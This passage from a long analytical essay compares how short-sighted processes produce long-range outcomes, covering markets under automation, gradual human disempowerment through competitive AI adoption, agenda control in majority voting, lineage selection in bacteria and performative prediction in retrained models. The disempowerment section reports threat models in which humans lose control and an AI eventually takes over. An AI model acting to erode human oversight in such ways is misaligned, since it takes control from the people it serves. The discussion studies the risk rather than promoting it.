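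Their result assumes that total resources stay within fixed bounds and that traders can insure against, or bet on, every possible event. When some of these trades are unavailable, attitudes to risk can also affect who survives, and traders with false beliefs can win. For example, someone who is too optimistic about investments may save more and become richer than someone who judges them correctly.

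Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would make differences in saving matter much more. At present, when the rich accumulate capital, returns fall and wages rise, which limits inequality. If machines could replace all workers, this correction would probably disappear. Without redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, or their heirs, and especially to those who saved most and invested for the long run. In a model by Restrepo (2025), workers' share of income also falls to zero. Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that this happens only if the return on capital always exceeds depreciation plus the return savers require.

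### Gradual disempowerment

Competition may also reward people for giving up long-term control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence through a series of locally sensible decisions to use AI, even if no AI system seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument with how institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. They think this dependence may do more than voting to keep institutions serving human interests. They point to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and so can more easily ignore them.

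AI could remove this dependence through competition. If AI makes better and faster decisions, a company that insists on close human oversight loses business to rivals that don't. States face similar pressure from military and economic competitors. People who expect AI to take over a kind of work also have less reason to train for it, which can speed up the change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI. Such teams could win because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well.

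As with the poisoned wells, each company gets the benefit of adopting AI but bears very little of the resulting loss of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues add that attempts to fix one institution can weaken another. For example, if a state taxes AI companies to support people who no longer earn wages, those people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether everyone would lose power. He argues that people would still own capital after wages disappeared and could have AI systems invest it for them. He thinks the most convincing versions of the scenario either require misaligned AI, which does not do what its owners want, or end with a few people holding power. Those few could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming and coordinate to prevent it. He guesses that all humans losing power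 despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that owning something on paper may bring little control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how they are spent. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power through rebellions and the threat of them, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, gave a different example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. This example shows that owners can fall behind, but not that humans as a whole can, since the wealth went to other people.

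Another reply from one of the paper's authors is that a leader might accept a deal that brings a hundred years of wealth and power, after which an AI takes over. If enough leaders did so, the others would need short-term power to stay in the competition, even if they cared about the distant future. This is the opposite of Becker's result, in which patient households get ahead because saving makes them richer. They would lose that advantage if the quickest way to get richer were to give up future control. Davidson doubts that competition requires giving up future control, because an owner could let AI systems make as much money as possible without oversight and still keep the proceeds.

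Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that gradual scenarios include feedback that speeds up the loss of control but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as political resistance. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could itself set off major social conflict before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and they warn that AI surveillance could make protest less effective. Both arguments are qualitative, so it is hard to say which kind of feedback would be stronger. The case that most people could lose influence this way is considerably more convincing than the case that everyone would.

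### Applying the three tests

For the payoff test, suppose the harvest will be worth 2,000 instead of 1,000. Today's price doubles to about 463. An owner who would have felled the trees for 300 now leaves them standing, but only because the expected resale price has risen from 243. The market therefore passes the test, although an owner who looks only at next year's price does not respond to the harvest directly. The market for the poisoned wells fails the test, since doubling the number of victims would not change the price. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, competition to adopt AI also fails, because a greater loss of human influence in the distant future would give each company very little extra reason to hold back.

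For the disturbance test, suppose a panic cuts the forest's price from 231 to 150. If traders expect the price to be back on course at 243 next year, they can earn 62% by buying now, and their bids push the price back up. If they expect the panic to last, one-year owners have much less reason to buy. Someone who can wait for the harvest would still earn about 6.5% a year, so a few long-term investors can help a market recover. Recovery is also where Jedlička disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues. If people regained control of some companies or governments, competition might take that control away again, or political resistance might spread.

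The removal test bans resale. A one-year owner then gains nothing by leaving the trees standing and will fell them for any positive price, even if a later harvest would be worth a million. An owner who can keep the forest for 30 years may still wait. One-year owners had the same horizon before the ban, but the resale price gave them a reason to preserve the forest.

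## Majority votes taken one at a time

Majority votes have no equivalent of a resale price, which gives a short-sighted owner a reason to protect a distant harvest. If voters compare only the two policies in front of them, they ignore where the winning policy may lead. Someone who plans the order of the votes can then take a group to an outcome that every member likes less than the starting point.

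### Three voters and four policies

Suppose a committee of three has to choose among policies a, b, c and d, which its members rank as follows.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a | d | c | b |
| Voter 2 | b | a | d | c |
| Voter 3 | c | b | a | d |

Policy a is in force. The chair proposes b, which voters 2 and 3 prefer to a, so b replaces a. She then proposes c, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to b, and finally d, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to c. The meeting ends with d, although all three voters prefer a.

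Each voter is on the winning side twice and the losing side once. Each win moves the policy up one place in that voter's ranking, but the loss moves it down three, so the policy ends one place lower in everyone's ranking than where it started. This can happen because a majority vote counts how many people prefer each option, but not how much the others lose.

The chair also has to stop at the right moment. A fourth vote, between d and a, would unanimously bring back a, and stopping after one or two votes would leave b or c. She can therefore get any of the four policies from the same voters and starting point.

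### McKelvey's theorem

The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that this problem is much more general. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, considered majority votes under three conditions:

- Each policy is a point in a space with at least two dimensions, such as a tax rate and a level of military spending.
- Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it.
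- There is no majority equilibrium, so for every policy there is another that would beat it.

Under these conditions, a finite chain of policies connects any starting point to any other point, and each policy in the chain beats the one before it.

The theorem describes which policies beat which. It gives an agenda setter power only under further assumptions, which Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) spell out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. Voters must vote sincerely, meaning for whichever of the two current options they prefer, even if the difference is tiny. The setter must know their preferences, control the proposals and their order, and be free to hold as many votes as she needs. She can then plan a series of votes that leads from any policy to her own favourite, however extreme.

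The third condition fails when policies lie along a single line and each voter likes them less the further they are from an ideal point. The median voter's ideal point then beats every other policy. In two dimensions, an equilibrium requires a rare symmetry. For an odd number of voters with different ideal points, one voter's ideal point must be at the equilibrium and the others must form pairs on directly opposite sides of it.

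McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to almost any two points and to much more general preferences. The preferences only have to be continuous, as long as no two voters' preferences coincide locally. McKelvey concluded that agendas can reach virtually any policy, including ones that everybody likes less than some alternative.

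### Why a chain of votes can lead so far

In a simple case, three voters' ideal points are the corners of an equilateral triangle, with units chosen so that each side is 1 from the centre and each corner is 2 from it. If the current policy is reflected in one side of the triangle, the voters at the two ends of that side are equally far from the policy and its mirror image. Moving the mirror image slightly towards that side gives a proposal that is closer to both voters than the current policy is, so it wins both their votes.

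If the current policy is at the centre, one such vote moves it almost 2 away, outside the triangle. If each vote uses a different side from the last, the next four can take the policy to nearly 3.5, 5.3, 6.9 and 8.7 from the centre. A majority then prefers almost anything closer in, so a sixth vote can move the policy to any point within 6.5 of the centre, including points more than three times as far out as any voter's ideal point.

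Miller (2014) sketches the general argument for an odd number of voters in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*. It uses median lines instead of the sides of a triangle. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side. Without an equilibrium, these lines do not all cross at one point, and the setter can always reflect the current policy across at least one of them to move it further out. She repeats this until the policy is so far out that a majority prefers her target, which she then proposes.

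### How rules and distance limit the setter

The theorem guarantees a finite number of votes, but that number may be impractically large. Feld and colleagues measure the difficulty with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. In the triangle, it is the circle that just touches all three sides. No single vote can take the policy outwards by more than twice the yolk's radius, and coming close to this limit makes the policy jump back and forth across the space. But the setter needs at most two votes to reach any point closer to the centre than the current policy.

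With many voters, the yolk is usually small. Miller describes simulations in which its radius shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of voters, so quadrupling the voters roughly halves it. But if voters are polarized into two opposed clusters of nearly equal size, as in the US House of Representatives, the yolk can be much larger and lie next to the majority's cluster.

A limit on the size of each change restricts the setter further. Feld and colleagues give an example with a yolk of radius 1 and a maximum change of 6 per vote. The setter can move outwards by 2 when she is at a distance of 2 from the centre, but by less than 0.6 at a distance of 10.

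Legislatures in the British and American tradition normally vote on the status quo last. In the committee, a would then face whatever survived the earlier votes, and since only b beats a, the chair could not get c or d. Another rule allows proposals to change only one dimension at a time, which also creates a stable outcome. A third rule requires larger majorities. With two dimensions, some policy is always unbeatable if a change needs more than two-thirds of the votes, and with three dimensions the threshold is three-quarters. But a group that requires larger majorities may be unable to change a policy that most of its members dislike.

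One could also take the agenda away from the chair. Gersbach and Valkanova (2024), in *Voting with Random Proposers*, study a procedure in which each proposal comes from a randomly chosen member and only the winner of the last vote takes effect. They assume that members look ahead and that policies lie along a line. Under certain assumptions about how preferences are distributed, most early proposers do best by suggesting the median voter's favourite policy, because a proposal nearer their own ideal might let a later proposer pull the result to the opposite side. Two rounds are often enough to reach the median. The result shows how to restrain a biased chair, but it doesn't show how to remove the cycles in McKelvey's theorem, because a majority equilibrium already exists when policies lie along a line.

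### Voters who look ahead

A far-sighted voter judges each option by the final policy it would lead to, much as an agent with a value function does. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) uses the same three rankings to show when this foresight helps. The agenda setter ranks the policies d, c, b, a from best to worst, and she wants the committee to move from a to b to c to d.

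If the chair has to announce the whole agenda in advance, she cannot get voters who look ahead to choose d. Suppose she announces b, c and d. The voters accept b but then reject c, because they foresee that c would lose to d, and a majority prefers b to d. The chair does better by announcing c and then b. Rejecting c would lead to b, and a majority prefers c to b, so the voters accept c and keep it in the second vote.

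She cannot get d with any fixed agenda because a covers it. Policy x covers policy y if x beats y and every policy that beats x also beats y. Here a beats d, and b, the only policy that beats a, also beats d. More generally, when far-sighted voters know the agenda in advance, the setter can reach only policies that the starting policy does not cover. The uncovered set, made up of the policies that no other policy covers, lies within four yolk radii of the centre. In Miller's computer examples, its edge is about 2 to 2.5 radii from the centre.

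This protection disappears if the chair can choose each proposal after seeing the previous result. Suppose there are three votes, and work backwards:

1. If a is still in force at the last vote, the chair proposes b and wins.
2. With two votes left, holding on to a would therefore lead to b. A majority prefers c to b, so the chair can get c.
3. With three votes left, holding on to a would lead to c. A majority prefers d to c, so the chair can get d.

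She proposes b, c and d, just as she did with myopic voters, but now voters 1 and 2 support every proposal. Both would rather keep a, but they can't, because voter 2 would join voter 3 in voting to replace a with b at the last vote.

The chair can act greedily, proposing in each round her favourite among the policies that a majority prefers to the current one. She does not need a long-range plan. Ali and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds, the chair gets her favourite policy from every starting point if and only if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition holds when the group is dividing money, and almost always holds when voters judge policies by distance from their ideal points in three or more dimensions. It fails when policies lie on a line, because the chair cannot improve on any policy between the median voter's ideal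 point and her own.

The setter's power also depends on the deadline. Ali and colleagues cite earlier models in which talks can continue indefinitely, and the setter is severely limited because any decision can be reopened. Far-sighted voters are therefore safer with an agenda they know in advance, or with no final vote, than with a setter who can adapt her proposals until a deadline.

### How often cycles occur

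Majority cycles seem to be rare in elections. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed the observed cases and concluded that the practical importance of cycles was still unsettled. The more recent *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* analysed 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them.

This is good evidence that voters seldom have cyclical majorities among the parties or candidates on a ballot. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, where a chair who drafts amendments can look for an additional option that completes a cycle. Real agenda setters also know less about voters' preferences than the setter in the theorem does, which makes it harder to carry out a long, planned series of votes.

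Cycles may also matter little when nobody is exploiting them. Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel (1981), in *Limiting Distributions for Continuous State Markov Voting Models*, studied votes in which chance picks each new proposal from those that would beat the current policy. If an equilibrium almost exists, the policy spends most of its time near the centre, even though a chain of majority votes connects every point to every other. They call this chaos "not probabilistically significant".

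### The same voters with a random and a planned agenda

Two committees have the original rankings and myopic voters, and both start with policy a. In the first, a computer picks each proposal at random from the three policies not in force. In the second, a chair plans three votes and cares only about the final policy, which is worth 10 to her if it is d, 5 if a, 2 if b and nothing if c.

The planning chair gets d every time, but the random agenda produces d after three votes only if the computer picks b, c and d in that order, a 1 in 27 chance. Over a very long series of votes, the random agenda leaves a in force 30% of the time, b 40%, c 20% and d 10%.

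The payoff test lowers the value of d to the chair from 10 to 4. When d is worth 10, she opens with b, which she likes less than a, because it leads to d. When d is worth 4, she makes no proposal and keeps a. The planned agenda passes the test because the distant payoff changes her present step. A greedy chair would have kept a in both cases, since the only policy that can replace it is one she likes less. The random agenda fails the test because the computer's draws do not depend on what d is worth to anyone. In both committees, a voter choosing between a and b votes the same way whatever may follow.

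For the disturbance test, suppose someone reinstates a after the second vote. If the chair can hold three more votes, she takes the committee through b and c to d again. Under the random agenda, the committee does not head back to d or settle on any other policy, although the long-run percentages stay the same. If policies are spread over a plane, random proposals can bring a disturbed policy back towards the centre, but only the way a ball rolls back to the bottom of a valley.

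The removal test could be applied to either the policy that passes from each vote to the next or the chair's plan. If every vote started again from a, only b could win, and neither committee would reach d. Replacing the chair's plan with random draws leaves the voters and the voting rule intact, but the chance of d after three votes falls from certainty to 1 in 27. The long horizon was in the chair's ordering of the votes, just as it could be in a program that orders the calls to a language model.

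## Natural selection

Natural selection resembles the committee with the random agenda in that mutations arise regardless of where they might lead, and each one spreads or disappears according to its effects at the time. Yet the process has produced enzymes, eyes and brains, which no single mutation could have created.

Natural selection produces long-range outcomes mainly by accumulating small improvements. Competition among whole lineages (lines of descent) takes many more generations, but it can favor traits with longer-term benefits and even make useful mutations more common.

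### Why selection is myopic

Suppose a population of bacteria contains two variants, A and B, which leave w_A and w_B offspring per generation on average. The ratio of A to B then changes by the same factor every generation:

(A/B)ₜ₊₁ = (A/B)ₜ × w_A/w_B

If A reproduces 1% faster than B and starts as one cell in a million, it makes up half the population after about 1,390 generations, unless chance eliminates it early. The formula uses current rates of reproduction, which biologists call fitness, and has no term for what A's descendants might later become.

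A variant with excellent prospects can therefore die out. Suppose C reproduces 1% more slowly than its competitors but could eventually acquire a mutation that doubles its growth. If C starts as half the population and the mutation does not occur, only about one cell in 500 million is still C after 2,000 generations. In a population of N cells, a variant with a small disadvantage s lasts roughly ln(N)/s generations. With 500 million cells and a disadvantage of 10%, the mutation would have to occur within about 200 generations.

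Natural selection can produce organisms that are not short-sighted. A squirrel buries nuts in autumn and eats them in winter because squirrels that did so in the past left more offspring. Each step of selection is a generation, so the winter meal falls within the horizon even though it comes months after the nuts are buried.

### Steps that each pay for themselves

Selection can build something complicated if every step towards it is an improvement. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, tested how often this holds for an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics. Five mutations together make the enzyme tens of thousands of times more effective against the drug cefotaxime. The mutations could occur in 120 orders.

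The researchers built all 32 combinations of the five mutations, put them into *E. coli* bacteria and measured how much cefotaxime it took to stop each one from growing. They assumed that mutations arrive one at a time and spread only if they increase resistance. In 102 of the 120 orders, at least one step brings no improvement, so selection cannot follow them. In the simplest version of their model, this is the most likely of the 18 remaining orders:

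| Mutation added | Resistance (micrograms per millilitre) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.088 |
| G238S | 1.4 |
| E104K | 360 |
| A42G | 2,100 |
| M182T | 2,900 |
| g4205a | 4,100 |

The order of mutations matters because the effect of each one depends on which others are already present. G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down the drug but also less stable. M182T makes the enzyme more stable. On its own, M182T does not increase resistance, but after G238S it raises resistance from 1.4 to 32. A population can therefore acquire G238S and then M182T, but not the other way round.

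Selection could reach the best version of this enzyme without foresight and without getting stuck partway, because each of the other 31 versions was one mutation away from a better one. But Weinreich and colleagues estimated that half of all populations would acquire the mutations in one of only four orders, or one of two if larger improvements are more likely to spread. Allowing neutral changes and double mutations opens thousands more routes, although evolution remains highly repeatable. The study covered only five mutations and one drug, and it left out genes that bacteria acquire from each other.

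### How *E. coli* came to eat citrate

Sometimes the useful step is not available at the start. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. Each day, his laboratory moved 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where it grew about a hundredfold. It also froze samples every 500 generations, which it could later revive. The bacteria lived on a small amount of glucose. The liquid also contained plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present.

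*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes how one of the flasks turned unusually cloudy in January 2003. Contamination had caused every earlier case, so the laboratory threw the population away and restarted it from a frozen sample. Within three weeks the new flask was cloudy too, and tests showed the bacteria were growing on citrate. Weak citrate users had appeared shortly before generation 31,500. Stronger ones became the majority after generation 33,000, and the population grew several times larger.

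This could have resulted from one extremely rare mutation that might have happened at any time, or earlier mutations could have made it more likely. To find out, Blount revived bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. He found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often, though still very rarely. Earlier mutations had therefore made the change more likely.

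*E. coli* already had a gene for taking up citrate, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. A duplication placed a copy of the gene next to a stretch of DNA that switches genes on in oxygen, and further copies then strengthened the bacteria's ability to use citrate. According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, access to citrate would at first have been harmful, and became slightly beneficial only after the bacteria had adapted to feeding on acetate, a waste product of other cells. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, add that the outcome also depended on weaker competition. Mutations with large benefits had become rare by then, so a weak citrate user could survive long enough to improve.

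The bacteria adapted to acetate because it was useful, and the later opportunity to use citrate played no part. Minnich and Hovde, in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute how much the episode shows about evolution in general. They argue that Lenski's starting strain lacked a working copy of a key gene, and that with another common strain all twelve populations would probably have used citrate quickly. If they are right, the long wait was peculiar to that strain. The replays still show that, for this strain, the population's history changed what it could evolve next.

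### Slower bacteria that won in the end

History can also give one lineage better prospects than another. Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, revived bacteria from generation 500 of Lenski's experiment and compared two from the lineage that later took over its population with two from lineages that later died out. The eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the others, and would have gone extinct in about 350 generations if that gap had persisted.

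The eventual winners could have survived by luck. To test this, Woods and colleagues started ten new populations from each of the four bacteria and let them evolve for 883 generations. By the end, the eventual winners' descendants were on average 2.1% fitter than the eventual losers'. Not every winner beat every loser, but the pattern was too consistent for luck to be a good explanation.

The losers had a mutation that changed how tightly their DNA was coiled. It helped them at the time but made later mutations in a gene called spoT nearly useless. Mutations in spoT appeared in 6 of the 20 populations descended from the eventual winners and in none of the 20 descended from the losers. A spoT mutation from Lenski's original population gave an eventual winner a large advantage but had no significant effect in an eventual loser.

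Nothing protected the eventual winners while they were behind. They survived because the population was large and their disadvantage was small enough to leave them time for several improvements. With half the time or twice the disadvantage, they might have died out despite their better long-term prospects.

*Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* points out that Woods and colleagues measured fitness over a single day, or about seven generations. One could also measure it over 883 generations, by tagging two lineages, growing them together and counting their descendants at the end. Bacteria that are less fit over seven generations might then be fitter over 883. It is unclear how often this matters outside the laboratory. The biologist Michael Desai told Akst, in *Evolvability, observed*, that selection on such differences in natural populations would depend on many things researchers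 do not understand.

### An experiment that selected whole lineages

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) made selection among lineages much stronger by removing every lineage that failed to adapt in time. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium with two forms. One produces large amounts of cellulose and builds a mat on the surface of the liquid, while the other produces none. Each form creates conditions that favour the other. Cells without cellulose can colonise an existing mat, but when there is no mat, they use up the oxygen below the surface, which gives an advantage to mutants that can live at the surface.

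The researchers repeated the following cycle:

1. Start a vial with a single colony of mat-builders. After six days, spread a sample on a plate and look for a colony that makes no cellulose.
2. Use one such colony to start a new vial. After three days, look for mat-builders.
3. If a lineage fails to produce the required form at either stage, discard it and replace it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage.

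The experiment had four groups, A to D, each with eight lineages descended from a single ancestor. Each vial started from one colony, so every switch required a new mutation.

Group D died out at the 48th switch. In groups A and C, lineages with damaged DNA repair took over. Their mutation rates were 300 and 350 times higher than before across the whole genome, which made the necessary mutations more common along with all the others. Group B survived for 80 switches. A single lineage eventually took over there, with no increase in its overall mutation rate.

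To find out how group B had done this, Barnett and colleagues sequenced 482 bacterial samples and put 548 mutations across 84 genes in order. One regulatory gene became the main target and eventually accounted for 306 of the group's 520 switches. In 186 of these, the cell had gained or lost copies of a seven-letter DNA sequence near the start of the gene.

Cells read genes in groups of three letters. An extra seven letters shift these groups and disable the gene, so the cell starts making cellulose. Losing the extra copy, or gaining two more, restores the gene. Repeated sequences also make copying errors more likely, because the two strands of DNA can slip and pair in the wrong place. In the most recent common ancestor of the surviving lineages, these errors were three times as frequent in this gene as they were in the original bacteria. A second copy of the sequence raised the rate another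 150-fold, and with six copies it was over 10,000 times the original rate. As these mutations became common, the share of lineages that died at each switch fell from 26% to 10%.

Short-sighted steps also prepared the gene for this role. Before the repeat became important, 24 mutations had alternately disabled and restored the gene. Several of the restoring mutations made the cell read the gene more often, eventually about 30 times as often as in the ancestor. DNA that a cell reads often also mutates more. Each of these mutations spread because it produced the form that did best in the vial at the time. But lineages that reached the same form through different mutations differed in how well they could switch back, and the replacement rule favoured those that could.

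Two control measurements showed that the high rate was specific to this location. The overall mutation rate in group B had not changed. When the researchers put a copy of the original gene elsewhere in the evolved bacteria's genome, that copy's error rate was not significantly raised. They also concluded from the family trees that all four groups would have died out early if surviving lineages had not replaced failed ones.

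Lineage selection can produce a gene like this, but it did so in only one group in four. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that such strict selection on lineages is probably uncommon in nature. They think disease-causing bacteria may be an exception, because a host's immune system repeatedly wipes out lineages that fail to change. Many of these bacteria do have genes with similar repeats.

### How a faster mutation rate helps a lineage switch in time

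Suppose a lineage can switch only through one kind of mutation, which happens with probability μ at each cell division, and that the mutation must occur in one of the first n divisions to leave enough time for the new form to spread. The chance of switching in time is:

P = 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−μn)

The table uses an invented starting rate of one mutation per 100 million divisions and compares a large vial with a small one.

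| Mutation rate | Chance with 10 million divisions | Chance with 50,000 divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.5% | 0.05% |
| 3 times higher | 26% | 0.15% |
| 450 times higher | nearly 100% | 20% |
| 10,000 times higher | nearly 100% | 99% |

At the original rate, a lineage in the large vial would have less than a one in ten billion chance of making ten switches in a row. The real bacteria did much better because they could switch through many different mutations. Increasing the rate 450-fold almost guarantees success in the large vial, so a further increase brings little benefit. In the small vial, the highest rate turns probable failure into almost certain success.

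Barnett and colleagues saw a similar pattern. In the main experiment, lineages that had gained several copies of the sequence always went back to one eventually. The researchers then started 32 lineages from a bacterium with one extra copy, used populations a thirtieth of the size and allowed only 24 hours per switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these failed to make the next switch and died. Lineages that had instead gained copies replaced them. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had as many as 16.

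### Did evolution gain foresight?

The Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), a press release about the experiment, presents the result as a challenge to the view that evolution lacks foresight. Barnett and colleagues are more careful. They describe evolution by natural selection as a blind process and say only that mutation "appears to anticipate" changes in the environment.

The bacteria's ancestors had already switched back and forth dozens of times, and lineages that switched poorly had died out. The gene's repeated sequence is a stored estimate of the future based entirely on that past. If the researchers had introduced a third target form, rapid changes in this gene would probably not have helped. If they had stopped alternating the target, the gene would have kept producing cells of the wrong form.

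A bias in mutation does not imply anticipation either. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) reviews evidence that some kinds of mutation are always more common than others. In one experiment it describes, researchers changed this bias in *E. coli*. Strains that produced more of the normally rare kinds had access to more beneficial mutations, while strains with a stronger version of the usual bias had access to up to ten times fewer. A bias can therefore help or hinder adaptation without having been selected for that purpose.

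In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) directly tested how well evolved biases prepare a population for new conditions. They used digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for space. Programs that performed certain logical tasks ran faster and so reproduced faster. In some populations, the rewarded tasks alternated between two sets, on average every 3, 30 or 300 generations. In others, the tasks stayed the same or changed at random. The researchers did not remove lineages that adapted slowly, so any selection among lineages came from ordinary competition.

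After about 30,000 generations, the researchers took the most common program from each population and examined every version that differed from it by one or two mutations, over three million in all. They counted how many of these were perfectly adapted to the other set of tasks. The median was about 45,800 when the environment had switched every 30 generations and about 4,600 when it had switched every 300. It was 16 when the tasks had changed at random and at most 1 when they had stayed the same. Switching predictably between the two sets of tasks had thus made mutations that adapted a program to the other set much more common.

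This gave the programs no advantage in an environment with 127 new tasks when the mutation rate had been fixed throughout, and programs from all the populations adapted about equally well. In a second set of experiments, the mutation rate could also evolve, and it stayed much higher in populations whose environments had changed every 30 generations, whether predictably or not. These populations learned more of the new tasks than the original program did. When Kumawat and colleagues gave the evolved mutation rates to programs from the first set, the same differences appeared.

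A high mutation rate is useful in an unfamiliar environment because it produces more variants of every kind, though some of them are harmful. *What is adaptation by natural selection* reports that half of Lenski's twelve populations evolved very high mutation rates, but that several later evolved lower ones. Lineage selection can therefore prepare a population for changes that resemble those its ancestors survived. For other changes, it can at best leave the population with more variation to draw on.

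### Limits on how far selection can reach

Selection can drive a population to extinction, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. Suppose all the bacteria in a population depend on an enzyme that only some of them make and release. Cells that don't make it save energy and reproduce 5% faster, but the whole population dies if fewer than a fifth of its members make the enzyme. Selection favours the non-producers in every generation, so if they start as one cell in a million, they pass four-fifths of the population after about 310 generations, and the population dies. Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer observed something similar in 2003 in *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium that cooperates to survive starvation. Some strains that exploited this cooperation spread through mixed populations and then caused them to collapse.

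Lineage selection can counteract this if there are many separate populations and those that survive replace those that die. It works only if populations with non-producers die faster than non-producers can spread to new populations. It cannot work with a single population, because there is no other population to replace it if it dies.

Selection may also take too long to reach a result. Artem Kaznatcheev showed in 2019 that evolution can need exponentially many steps to reach a fitness peak, even if there is only one peak and a short route of improvements leads to it. If the fittest available mutant always takes over, the population can, in the worst cases, follow a very long series of improvements instead of the short one.

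For example, suppose the long route doubles in length with every two additional genes. With 100 genes, it would have about 2⁵⁰ steps, or a million billion. At one step per hour, evolution would take around 130 billion years to finish it, while the short route needs at most 100 changes. Kaznatcheev also described harder cases in which, under a standard assumption in computer science, no evolutionary process can find even a local peak in a reasonable time. These are worst-case results, and nobody knows how common such cases are in nature. The enzyme that Weinreich and colleagues studied is an easy case, since five steps were enough.

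### Applying the three tests

Selection among individual bacteria fails the payoff test. If citrate had been ten times as nourishing to any cell that could use it, the first 30,000 generations of Lenski's experiment would presumably have gone the same way, because no cell could yet benefit.

Selection among lineages can pass it. Barnett and colleagues cut the time for each switch to 24 hours, which made fast switching more valuable in the future. A bacterium that lost its extra copy still made the first switch, but the lineages that lasted had gained copies. The change had to apply over several switches, because lineages cannot respond to a future requirement until some have failed to meet it. Patient traders come to dominate a market in the same way, and an outer loop can likewise favour far-sighted machine learners.

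The results differ on the disturbance test. If someone reverses one of the five mutations in the resistant enzyme, selection for resistance will tend to restore it, because none of the 32 versions is better than the complete one. The ability to use citrate was less secure, since Blount found no citrate users when he restarted evolution from early samples. In Barnett's experiment, groups A, B and C started from different ancestors and became better at switching through different genetic changes. This is good evidence that lineage selection was steering towards that ability. Group D shows that this steering also had a limited basin, because once every lineage had failed, none was left to copy.

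Removing heredity would be a poor removal test because it would stop all selection. A better test removes only the extra copies of the seven-letter sequence. The bacteria would still grow and compete in each vial as before, but they would take much longer to produce the next form. One could instead keep the extra copies and stop replacing failed lineages. The bacteria would switch quickly for a while, but lineages slowed by mutations would no longer be replaced, and the ability to switch quickly would gradually decay.

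## Learning systems that change their own future data

The bacteria in Barnett's vials changed the conditions that their descendants faced. Many machine-learning systems similarly change the data they will later be trained on. A traffic app that predicts a clear road sends drivers onto it, and a bank that expects a customer to default may charge an interest rate that makes default more likely. The systems then learn from the traffic jams and defaults they helped cause.

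Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts (*Performative Prediction*, 2020). A system that makes such predictions can reach a distant result that nobody chose, even if it is only ever trained to fit the latest data. If an outer loop also selects among many learners, even those with a discount factor of 0 can begin to give up reward now for more reward later.

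### Retraining until the prediction comes true

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. They collect new data, fit a new model, put it into use and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues write one round as:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θₜ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, ℓ is the loss (a measure of error), and D(θₜ) is the distribution of data that results from using the current model. Each round is myopic because it finds the model that best fits the data from the current model, without accounting for how the new model will change the data again.

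For example, suppose a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominent places to videos with high predictions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes this kind of feedback with a simple formula, in which watch time is the sum of a part that does not depend on the model and a multiple of the prediction. If people would watch a video for 2 minutes without any promotion, and each predicted minute adds half a minute, then:

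watch time = 2 + 0.5 × prediction

A platform that starts by predicting 2 minutes observes 3. After retraining, it predicts 3 and observes 3.5, then predicts 3.5 and observes 3.75. The predictions settle at 4, the only prediction that matches what the platform observes after making it. A platform that starts at 10 goes to 7, 5.5 and 4.75, and also ends at 4, although nobody chose this number or compared it with any other.

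Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. They proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

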